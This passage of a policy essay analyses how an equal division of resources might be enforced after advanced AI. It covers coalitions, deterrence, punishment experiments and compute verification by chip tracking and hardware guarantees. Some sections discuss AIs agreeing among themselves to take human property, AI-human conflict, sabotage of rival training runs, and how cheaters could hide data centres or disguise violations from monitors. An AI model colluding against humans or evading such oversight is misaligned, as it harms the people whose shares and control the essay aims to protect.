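Whether a dominant enforcer is worth the risk depends on the alternative. Let *q* be the probability that it stays faithful and everyone keeps an equal share, and suppose that people otherwise get nothing. Let *r* be the probability that distributed enforcement holds. If it fails, suppose that people keep a fraction *f* of their equal share on average, because no single party is strong enough to take everything. Dominance then gives people more on average only if

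*q* > *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*

For example, if *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3, then *q* must exceed 0.72. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the three quantities, but they show that a dominant enforcer may need to be considerably more reliable than the coalition it replaces, because its failures are worse.

| Chance that distributed enforcement holds | Needed *q* if people keep nothing when it fails | If they keep 30% of a share | If they keep 60% |
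|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Someone who thinks distributed enforcement will almost certainly fail can therefore accept quite a risky enforcer. If a coalition has a 10% chance of holding and its collapse would leave people with nothing, an enforcer with an 11% chance of staying faithful is better. Much of the disagreement about dominance may come from different guesses about *r* and *f*.

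The threshold in the example also depends on how people value resources. If value grows with the square root of resources, keeping 30% of a share is worth about 55% as much as keeping all of it, and the threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.82. People who mainly want to avoid destitution should therefore demand more of a dominant enforcer.

An unfaithful enforcer might still leave people with plenty. Bostrom imagines one slightly generous person who owns 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1% of them to the existing human population. Everyone would receive about ten solar systems, which is more than enough for almost any personal need. People who care only about having plenty might worry less about who controls the enforcer if they trust the winner to be generous. But someone who wants equal shares would still have lost nearly everything the guarantee promised. Bostrom also doubts that anxious parties would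 find such scenarios realistic enough beforehand to refrain from desperate moves.

The rule treats each arrangement as succeeding or failing once, but a coalition may recover from a failure. Suppose a coalition has a 2% chance of breaking down each year it is working, and a 10% chance of re-forming each year it is broken. In the long run, it will be working about 83% of the time. If people keep 30% of an equal share during breakdowns, they will have about 88% of an equal share on average. A dominant enforcer with a 0.1% chance of permanent betrayal each year does better at first, but the average share under it falls below 88% after about 125 years and to 37% after a thousand.

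This advantage disappears if a breakdown can let one party become dominant and take everything. If the coalition also faced a 0.2% chance of such a takeover each year, people would expect only about 12% of an equal share after a thousand years, and the dominant enforcer would be the better choice.

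## Enforcement by a coalition of comparable powers

Several parties can uphold a rule that none of them could uphold alone. They have to agree on what counts as a breach, expect one another to respond, and respond strongly enough that the violator makes no net gain.

Suppose four parties each own a quarter of all resources, but one of them has twice the military strength of each of the others. Fights are decisive (*m* = 3 in Hirshleifer's contest model) and destroy a fifth of what the fighters own. If the strong party attacks one neighbour and the other two stay out, it wins 89% of the time, well above the 62.5% that would make the attack worthwhile. If one bystander helps the victim, the attacker's chance falls to 50%. If both help, it falls to 23%.

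The two bystanders have a selfish reason to help the victim. If the attacker took over the victim's strength, it would have a three-to-two advantage over both bystanders combined and would beat them 77% of the time. If they join the victim immediately, the defenders have the three-to-two advantage instead.

Deterrence can work even if help is uncertain. If the attacker can gain only the victim's share, the attack isn't worth the risk as long as each of the two bystanders independently has at least a 36% chance of joining in. If the attacker could also seize the shares of everyone it defeats, that chance would have to be about 69%. But each bystander would prefer the other to fight, and the attacker can offer either of them a share of what it seizes.

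### Why bystanders stay out

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses this problem for citizens who want to restrain a ruler. The ruler can violate one group's rights as long as the other group goes along with it. If both groups resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses power.

Suppose each group has 10 units. The ruler tries to take 4 from the first group, give 1 to the second and keep 3. Resisting costs a group 1 unit, whether or not it works. If both resist, the ruler fails and each group ends up with 9. If the second group accepts the bribe, it has 11, while the first has 6, or 5 if it resists alone. If this happens only once, the second group therefore takes the bribe, and the first group gives in because it expects this.

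Repeated encounters can change the result. If the groups stop helping each other and the ruler picks a victim at random every year, each group averages 8.5 units a year instead of 10. A group that takes the bribe then gains 2 units now but loses an average of 1.5 in every later year. It does better by resisting if it values a unit next year at least 57% as much as a unit this year.

A clever ruler would always rob the same group, so the other group would get 11 units every year and never have a reason to help the victims. The ruler can also threaten to rob any group that refuses a bribe next, so repetition helps the ruler as well as the citizens. Weingast concludes that citizens struggle to resolve such asymmetries without some central way of coordinating.

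When each group does expect the other to resist, the ruler leaves both alone and neither has to resist. The limit on his power is then *self-enforcing*, meaning that he respects it because breaking it would leave him worse off. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. Charles II had moved against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories too, and leaders of both parties helped to remove him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed royal acts that both parties regarded as violations, which made it easier for them to unite against any later king who repeated those acts.

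In laboratory experiments, communication helps people resist a leader who might take from them, but often not enough to deter the leader. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, had a leader decide whether to take from people who could resist. Without communication, leaders left everyone alone only 7% of the time. When the potential victims could send each other non-binding messages about whether they would resist, this rose to 25–37%, depending on when they could talk. Leaders who could read the messages used them to decide whom to take from.

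The parties to an equal-share guarantee would mostly be governments and companies, which decide as groups. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) reports an experiment in which groups made the decisions. They robbed and resisted at the same rates as individuals, and communication again helped to deter leaders.

### Equal shares as the rule to defend

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can enforce law without a central power by refusing to deal with offenders or damaging their reputations. But they need a shared standard for deciding what deserves punishment, because otherwise one person's punishment looks to another like an unprovoked attack. Hadfield and Weingast propose that an institution, which needs no army of its own, should state this standard. The standard works only if it is stable,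 open, universal and clear.

Equal shares might serve as such a standard because they are a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. If ten parties are each supposed to have a tenth, everyone can see that a party with 15% has too much. If they had instead negotiated shares of 23%, 17%, 11% and so on, a party that wanted more could say that circumstances had changed since then, and the others might disagree with one another about whether that party was right.

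Supporters of giving every living human equal weight think no other division stands out as clearly. They think almost any reasonable division is so much better than a fight for world domination that the details aren't worth quibbling over. Each complication makes agreement harder and gives the parties another reason to race for the most powerful AI. Supporters also expect everyone to want to audit that AI's instructions, and simple instructions are easier to audit.

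Their opponents think it far more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, will negotiate an ad hoc division. Supporters reply that much of the world already accepts one person, one vote. Opponents answer that governments accepted it because they needed productive citizens, a need that could change. They add that governments rarely hold referendums on important decisions and never on launching nuclear weapons. Supporters consider the nuclear comparison unfair because a launch decision may have to be made within minutes, while people could take much longer to decide what values an AI should have.

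The supporters have a good argument about how people would choose if everyone took part. But which split seems obvious depends on who is negotiating. If three governments controlled all the advanced AI, they might find a third each just as obvious as an equal share for every person. That split would then be a focal point that helped them coordinate against everyone else.

A simple rule also leaves out anyone it doesn't mention. One participant in the debate would prefer to include human-like minds of other kinds, but accepts that "every living human" may be the only version people could agree on. When such minds appear, or when someone makes copies of herself, the members of a coalition could disagree in good faith about who is owed a share. An institution like the one Hadfield and Weingast propose could publish a ruling on the question before anyone had to fight over it.

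### What experiments show about punishment

A coalition also needs members who will give up some of their own resources to punish a breach that did not harm them directly. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each of ten periods, every member received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6.

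In one version of the experiment, members could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Someone who contributed nothing while the other three gave everything would earn 44 tokens. The first penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took away a tenth of the offender's earnings, in this case 4.4 tokens. A purely selfish person would never punish in the last period, because there would be no later period in which they could benefit from it.

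Members still punished those who gave little. In groups that stayed together, people who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average. In the last period, 82.5% of members gave all 20 tokens, while 53% gave nothing when the same people played without punishment.

Punishment worked less well when the groups changed every period. Contributions were still much higher than without punishment, but members never settled on a common amount. The most frequent contribution in the last period was 15 tokens, which only 14% of people chose. The groups that stayed together had the same power to punish, so their advantage probably came from a shared understanding of what each member should give.

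People will also join a community that can punish them. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, groups of 12 played 30 rounds, choosing each round between a community with rewards and penalties and one without. Each token spent on a penalty took three from the person penalized. By the last round, 93% of the 84 participants chose the community with penalties, and they earned more there. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% chose the community with penalties, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more.

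| Experiment | Average contribution in the last period without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, groups change every period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fehr and Gächter, groups stay together | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach | 3.2 | 19.3 |
| Lo Iacono and colleagues, Valencia (lowest with punishment) | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| Lo Iacono and colleagues, Zurich (highest with punishment) | 2.0 | 19.8 |

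These groups succeeded partly because punishment took more from the offender than from the punisher. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, studied groups of five in which each unit spent on punishment took only one unit from the offender, and cooperation declined steadily over 20 rounds. A coalition would face the same problem if its members lost as much as the violator when they punished a violation.

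Gross and colleagues then let members give some or all of their punishing power to others in the group. Cooperation now rose slightly on average. It increased in 17 of 27 groups, mainly those that gave power to a member who had reliably punished free riders. Those who held power earned less than average because they spent their own money on punishment. The researchers also imposed the same transfers of power on other groups, which did no better than groups in which everyone kept equal power.

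This experiment supports concentrating power to some extent, but not creating a dominant enforcer. Members could take their power back at the start of every round, which nobody could do once an enforcer had become dominant. The result fits a coalition whose members lend forces to a joint command and can recall them.

### When some members are stronger

The members of a real coalition would differ in strength. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a few very powerful actors can sometimes establish a pattern of behaviour through their punishments alone. Nikiforakis tested unequal power in *Asymmetric enforcement of cooperation in a social dilemma* by giving one player in a group of four more punishing power than the other three. These groups cooperated as much as groups of equals with the same average power. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones and punished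 more, but they also earned more.

Groups may leave punishment to their strongest member without discussing it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups did this even when the strongest member lost money by punishing. This keeps members from waiting for each other to act, but it leaves a coalition unprepared if the strongest member breaks the rule, because the others would have had no practice in acting without it.

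A weak party acting alone gains little by punishing a strong one. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which strong and weak players met in pairs. Players who had been selfish were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no additional benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

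Inequality may also make it harder to assemble enough force. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that giving people different resources and productivity could raise a group's total earnings when every contribution brought a proportional return, but lowered them when contributions had to reach a threshold. Joint defence is more like the second case, because help too small to defeat the attacker may achieve nothing. Reuben and Riedl, in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, found that groups used punishment less effectively, and aimed it less precisely at the worst free riders, when some members gained enough from the common good to pay for part of it alone.

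A treaty could address free riding among the enforcers by treating failure to help with enforcement as a breach. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let people choose between punishing offenders themselves and paying into a fund that punished offenders for them. When people who cooperated but would not pay for punishment could also be penalized, most chose the fund, even though it cost money when there was nobody to punish.

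Rewarding the enforcers could backfire. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished went on to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai think the payment obscures the message that the behaviour was wrong. If coalition members divided a violator's resources among themselves, shares would be unequal again, and observers might reasonably suspect the coalition of acting for profit. Confiscated resources should therefore go back to the victims.

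In all these experiments, people played for small sums and were sure to survive until the next round. The results are good evidence that many people will pay to uphold a fair rule, but much weaker evidence that governments would risk a devastating war to do so.

### Foragers and great powers

Some human groups have used this kind of enforcement when their lives were at risk. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that foraging bands stayed fairly equal because their members acted together against anyone who tried to dominate them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". The group might begin with gossip, ridicule or disobedience, and in extreme cases expel or kill the offender. Hunting weapons helped because even an unusually strong man could not protect himself from everyone else's spears and arrows.

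A forager who wanted to dominate the band also had few ways to do so in secret, and his companions could walk away. A party with advanced AI might build up its strength secretly in a data centre, and if it won, the others might have nowhere to go. The bands Boehm described show that equality can last without a ruler, but they lived in conditions that AI powers would have to recreate deliberately.

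Scholars of international relations have long debated whether cooperation between states needs a leader. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so severe because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Others developed this into *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that an open and orderly international system depends on one leading state, or hegemon.

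Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can continue after the hegemon declines. Through international institutions, states learn about each other's behaviour and can reach further agreements more easily. A government that cheats in one area also risks its reputation in others. Creating such institutions may require a hegemon, but maintaining them is easier, so states that still benefit from them have reason to keep them going.

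Even if Kindleberger was right, his argument would not show that equal shares need a dominant enforcer. A hegemon bears more than its share of the burden of keeping order, but other states together could usually defeat it. Keohane's answer is also limited here, because he studied economic relations among advanced capitalist countries, which, unlike Fearon's gunslingers, could survive being cheated and retaliate later.

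Keohane's mechanism is therefore most useful against small breaches. Hadfield and Weingast mention scholarship on "outcasting", in which states deny an offender the benefits of cooperation instead of attacking it. Members of an AI coalition could stop selling chip-making equipment to a power taking slightly more than its share. This would work only while the offender still needed the equipment.

### Deterrence between AI powers

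*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of mutual deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run, and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

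With this kind of deterrence, states don't have to wait for each other to act, because one capable rival may be enough to wreck a project. But a rival could also mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attack it. As with the keyholders who could switch off an enforcer, requiring several states to agree would prevent most needless attacks, but they might agree too late.

How long the other powers have to stop the strongest one depends on how fast it grows relative to them. Suppose four powers have 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the world's military strength. The strongest can defeat the other three together once it has more than half. If its strength grows by a factor of 1.25 a year relative to theirs, as the American economy does relative to the Chinese one in *AI 2040*, it passes 50% in just under four years. If the others agreed to act when it reached 40%, they would have about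 22 months left. If its relative strength grew 30-fold a year, it would pass 40% after about seven weeks and 50% about six weeks later.

The coalition therefore needs to limit strength as well as resources, and to set the limit low enough that members have time to respond. Under a rule that only required equal ownership, a party could spend its entire share on AI and weapons. A limit on strength is also harder to coordinate on than an equal split of resources. Anyone can divide resources by the number of people, but 40% of military strength is an arbitrary figure, and members could disagree for months about whether somebody had reached it. Better monitoring would narrow that disagreement.

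Sabotage also doesn't make shares equal by itself. It protects whatever balance of power exists when it begins, and states that could each prevent the others from dominating might still divide all the resources among themselves. Mutual deterrence would support equal shares only if these powers were as willing to respond when a weak country was robbed as when they were threatened themselves.

### When the strong protect only each other

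Members of a coalition can respect each other's property while taking everyone else's. They may hold back for fear of being robbed next, as in Jordan's pillage game, but a binding agreement about the loot would remove that fear.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hope that trade can protect the weaker side in a conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ from human goals. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes a game in which each side gets 3,000 units if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to fighting each other.

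Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, sue for damages and make ordinary contracts. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small trade, such as a company giving an AI some computing power in return for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to each than the 5,000 units it could get by attacking, and an attack would end the trading.

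The calculation assumes the parties are very patient. For peaceful trade to be worth more than 5,000 in total, each side has to value the next trade at more than 99.94% of the present one. That lets them discount the future by almost 20% a year if they trade every day, but by only about 0.06% a year if they trade annually.

Trade also does not remove the fear of being attacked first. A side that expects an attack still gains more by attacking (1,000 units) than by trying to trade (nothing). If long-run trade is worth 6,000 units, each side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will choose peace is enough. More valuable trade therefore reduces how confident each side must be in the other, but the two sides still have to coordinate on peace.

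Whether a coalition would uphold the guarantee depends largely on how much the weaker side can offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could find work even if AIs were better at everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. That may be true, but the work could still be worth much less to the AIs than the resources humans own. Suppose humans own 50% of all resources and their work adds 1% to the AIs' wealth. An AI coalition that could take the resources without much damage would gain far more by doing so than by trading. A larger guaranteed share would therefore require the weaker side to offer more in trade to protect it.

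In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan suggested that the initial model does not fit a side that knows it can win. Salib agreed that an AI could be too strong as well as too weak, but added that the value of continued trade might still give an AI that strong a reason for restraint.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs would not protect human property just to keep their own secure. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings and leave humans out. By analogy, someone who takes a hen's eggs keeps his neighbours' trust, because they don't regard him as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, whereas humans could not tell whether such a design would cheat them.

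The same piece describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Nobody could predict when the humans would take over, but it would be surprising if the mice stayed in charge. The comparison works best for superintelligences that neither need nor fear humans. It is less convincing for an earlier period, when people could still switch machines off, withhold supplies or support a rival power. The website itself gives reasons to doubt that many comparable AIs will exist, since one might dominate the others or several might merge.

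Human elites could make the same kind of bargain. Three AI companies and two governments might keep every promise to one another while dividing up the shares of people who have no advanced AI. Each would be in the position of the group in Weingast's model that receives a bribe every year. Uncertainty about who will be strong later might stop them, because each would have a reason to defend the weak in case it became weak itself. They would have to set up their response to a breach of the guarantee before that uncertainty ends.

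### When a ruler keeps the citizens' shares

A coalition of states could enforce equal shares between countries perfectly and still leave most people with almost nothing. Suppose a country of 100 million people receives the 100 million shares it was promised. Its ruler keeps 80%, gives 10% to a thousand supporters and leaves 10% for everyone else. A coalition that checks only the country's total would find no violation, even though each supporter gets 10,000 shares and an ordinary citizen gets about a tenth of one.

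The ruler has better reasons to pay his supporters than to pay the citizens. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that an absolute ruler can recruit only limited support, because supporters know he can break his promises of future rewards once he is secure. He does better if he organises them into a court that could bring him down. But this protects only members of the court, and a ruler with robot soldiers would need a much smaller court.

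An international guarantee might make this worse. Rulers who fear invasion have some reason to keep their people loyal and productive, and a coalition that protects every member's territory removes that fear. One critic thinks that if countries divided space by population, a dictator could end up ruling as many as 10⁵² future people. If the agreement were enforceable, other countries would be bound by their promise not to stop him.

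The coalition could pay individuals directly, but a government that controls their homes and computers can take the money afterwards. Letting people take their shares with them when they move abroad would protect them better. In the example, a citizen who left would become about ten times richer, and the ruler would lose whatever he had been taking from that person. He would therefore want to close the border, but a closed border is much harder to hide than diverted payments, and the agreement could count it as a breach.

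Medieval merchants used a similar threat. Hadfield and Weingast cite research on how coalitions of merchants obtained protection from rulers whom no law restrained. A ruler could rob a single trader without losing much, but a whole guild would respond by boycotting his city, and he needed its trade. The threat worked because the merchants could take their business elsewhere. After AGI, a ruler would not need most people's business, so their leverage would have to come from shares that he could not collect without them.

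Other states would still have to act when a ruler trapped or robbed his citizens. Invading a country with nuclear weapons and advanced AI could kill more people than it saved, and if the coalition required unanimity and the ruler was a member, he could veto the invasion. Autocrats in other member states might also refuse to condemn something they did themselves.

Withholding resources would be less dangerous than taking them back. *AI 2040* suggests releasing the resources of space in stages. If the coalition did this, it could hold a country's next instalment in trust until its citizens were free to collect it. A ruler who had already taken his citizens' resources would keep them, but he would have to fight the whole coalition to get more. This works only if the unreleased resources are beyond his reach and the other members don't divide them among themselves.

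## Shared monitoring and defence systems

A coalition can fail because its members notice a breach too late or decide not to help. In their chapter for Foresight Institute, Miller, Duettmann and Peterson propose having machines do much of the monitoring and defence. They call this a "multipolar active shield", taking the term "active shield" from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Many parties would each own part of a network of sensors and robotic defences, and no part could defeat the rest. The shield is meant to stop small groups from using cheap but devastating weapons, without creating the dangers of a world government.

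### How an active shield would work

Sensors record activity that might be dangerous and encrypt the data. Software then uses homomorphic encryption to analyse the data without decrypting them. It alerts people only when it finds something that all the parties have agreed to look for. Foresight Institute compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about its contents.

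Such safeguards can be technically possible and still not be adopted. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The project ended, and a system without those protections eventually replaced it.

If the sensors detect an attack, robots intervene automatically. The parts of the shield also monitor one another, and if one uses force against the agreed rules, the others jointly shut it down. Automating distributed enforcement in this way also makes it harder for bystanders to take a bribe or leave the fighting to others, because a party's machines could respond before its leaders had time to bargain. But this works only if leaders can't switch off their own part of the shield, and that restriction would also make it harder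 for them to stop a mistaken response.

Suppose ten parties each own a tenth of the shield. If four parts went rogue, the other six would still be one and a half times as strong, but six rogue parts could overpower the rest. Six parts could also fail together without any conspiracy if they all ran software with the same flaw. Foresight Institute wants the design to be open source, which makes a deliberate trick harder to hide, but if all the parts shared one design, they would all have any flaw that everyone had overlooked. The parties could reduce this risk by building their parts independently to the same rules.

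Protecting equal shares would be harder than stopping attacks, because the software would have to detect fraudulent contracts and parties gathering more than their share, which are harder to define than an explosion. It would also have to rely entirely on sensor data, which some owners would have reason to falsify.

The surveillance might have to extend into people's homes, because weapons based on advanced biotechnology or nanotechnology could be made in a small building. Nuclear tests are easier to monitor because hardly anyone has a private reason to do anything that looks like one. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson write that people should be "aghast" at such surveillance and do what they can to fight it. They propose the shield in case the surveillance comes anyway, so that no single body controls it. They also warn that misuse of the data would be harder to spot than misuse of force. The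 other parts of the shield can detect a robot attacking someone, but they may not detect a secret leak.

Foresight Institute has no simple answer to the danger of a first strike if one side is about to deploy its shield before the others. The parties would have to switch on their parts at the same time, and the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power to reach a balance. In the chapter, the institute also admits to a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover.

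### When cheating pays

A monitoring system doesn't have to catch every cheat. Let *e* be the chance that others detect a breach, *G* what the cheater gains if they don't, and *L* what it loses if they do. A risk-neutral party cheats if

(1 − *e*)*G* > *eL*

If *e* = 0.3 and *L* = 4*G*, the expected gain is 0.7*G* and the expected loss is 1.2*G*, so cheating isn't worthwhile. With a penalty that large, any detection chance above 20% is enough. An attacker who has to stay hidden can fail through a single mistake, just like a defender who has to block every attack. Some security researchers call this the "attacker's dilemma".

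*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this reasoning to agreements between rival states. It draws on the cryptographic concept of a covert adversary, a party who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection (Aumann and Lindell, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*). Earlier models mostly assumed either that parties follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, or that they will do anything to cheat. Protocols that were secure under the second assumption were usually too slow for practical use.

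Aumann and Lindell offer a weaker guarantee. Honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, but an attempt may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens one at random to check it, so someone who rigs one copy has an even chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten.

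Under equal shares, the penalty can't exceed what the cheater owns. Suppose ten parties hold a tenth each, and any party caught cheating loses its whole share. A party that could increase its share by 10% will stay honest if the chance of being caught is above 9%. If it could double its share, the chance has to be above 50%, and if it could take everything, above 90%. Loose monitoring can therefore deter small thefts but not a bid for total control. Larger breaches usually leave more traces, which makes detection more likely, but it has to be almost certain to deter such a bid.

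If the cheater is already too strong to punish when the others find out, *L* falls towards zero, and cheating is worthwhile however good the sensors are. The sensors therefore have to detect cheating early enough for the others to act.

A breach is more likely to be detected if it takes a long time or many steps. If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they have a 71% chance of noticing it within two years. Similarly, if one in every thousand computing jobs at a site breaks the rules, a random audit of 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and an audit of 3,000 jobs has a 95% chance.

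False alarms weaken deterrence. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the parties treat every anomaly as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse anomalies too easily, cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions. Suppose an honest party has a chance *f* of suffering the penalty by mistake. Cheating is then worthwhile if (1 − *e*)*G* > (*e* − *f*)*L*. In the example with *e* = 0.3 and *L* = 4*G*, cheating becomes worthwhile once *f* exceeds 12.5%. Deterrence is weaker still when there are several suspects, because one aggressive party draws suspicion away from the others, which makes it safer for them to attack too.

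Whoever detects a breach must also convince the rest of the coalition. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate that proves it to outsiders, and cheaters can't forge certificates to frame the innocent. The paper argues that because public exposure is much worse for a cheater than private detection, even a small chance of exposure may be enough to deter cheating. Such certificates work for rules that a cryptographic protocol can check, but they wouldn't identify who sent a drone.

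### What inspectors could verify

Most work on verifying AI agreements focuses on computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to check, partly because advanced AI requires it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that chips at known sites are fairly easy to control. Inspectors can watch them through cameras, measure their power use and, as a last resort, shut down the whole site. New chips are also traceable because few companies can make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the memory, and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

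Shared monitoring is weakest at finding undeclared chips. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

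Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, or 5% of the total. If military strength depended only on the number of chips, a secret project that owned all of these would be far too weak to defeat everyone else.

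But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. If that number keeps falling by about two thirds each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. A data centre with 11,000 chips is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

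An equal-share agreement would also have to cover robots, power stations, mines and rockets. Inspectors could probably track these while they still come from large factories with long supply chains, and they could count the output of the few suppliers that make essential parts, as they would with chips. Checking whether a party has exceeded its share would be harder, because the parties would first have to agree on how many robots are worth as much as a power station.

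Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in, but most of the more sophisticated methods that Scher and Thiergart examined needed years of research first. In the 1 December blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) explains that the technical tools still aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise conclude that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

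Shutting down data centres might be acceptable for a pause, but it would be a poor way to guarantee equal shares, because the data centres would produce much of the wealth to be shared. Enforcing the guarantee requires tools that can check machines while they run.

### Who would hold the keys

One way to do this is to build the rules into the hardware. In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, compare what the chip is doing with what its owner has declared, and control which other chips it can work with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.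 Similar processors might provide the kill switches that Trammell and Ho imagine for citizens who own machines.

The rules would have to change over time, and the later design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a process for updating them. Whoever can approve updates controls every chip that accepts them. A single government with that authority could switch off its rivals' AI and become a dominant enforcer without a larger army. If several governments have to approve each update, they face the same trade-off between the risk of abuse and the risk of deadlock as the keyholders of a shared off switch.

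Current American proposals would leave control with one country. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. The Commerce Department would choose among options such as inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which gives owners a chance to prepare.

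Chip-tracking technology is more advanced than the industry has publicly acknowledged. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster the company could implement a bill's tracking measures, which its industry association had called "potentially infeasible". Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would prevent advanced chips from operating or connecting without a licence. If that rule applied abroad, the United States could cut off computing power that other countries relied on to defend their shares.

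Cankaya proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Devices in the monitored data centre copy the traffic between its computers and turn it into short digital fingerprints. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the original records. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the owner has to feed them into a sealed computer system with no network connection. A record the owner has altered won't match its fingerprint. Each side then reruns the selected jobs on computers it made itself, and inspectors learn only what the two sides agreed in advance to reveal, such as whether a job broke a rule.

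The design would work with existing AI chips and could, in principle, use off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would still need guards and physical inspections. The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it.

| System | Status in late 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
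| Satellite searches for large data centres | In use | Anyone with access to good images |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Exists | Nvidia's customers |
| Tracking under the Chip Security Act | Bill under negotiation | US government |
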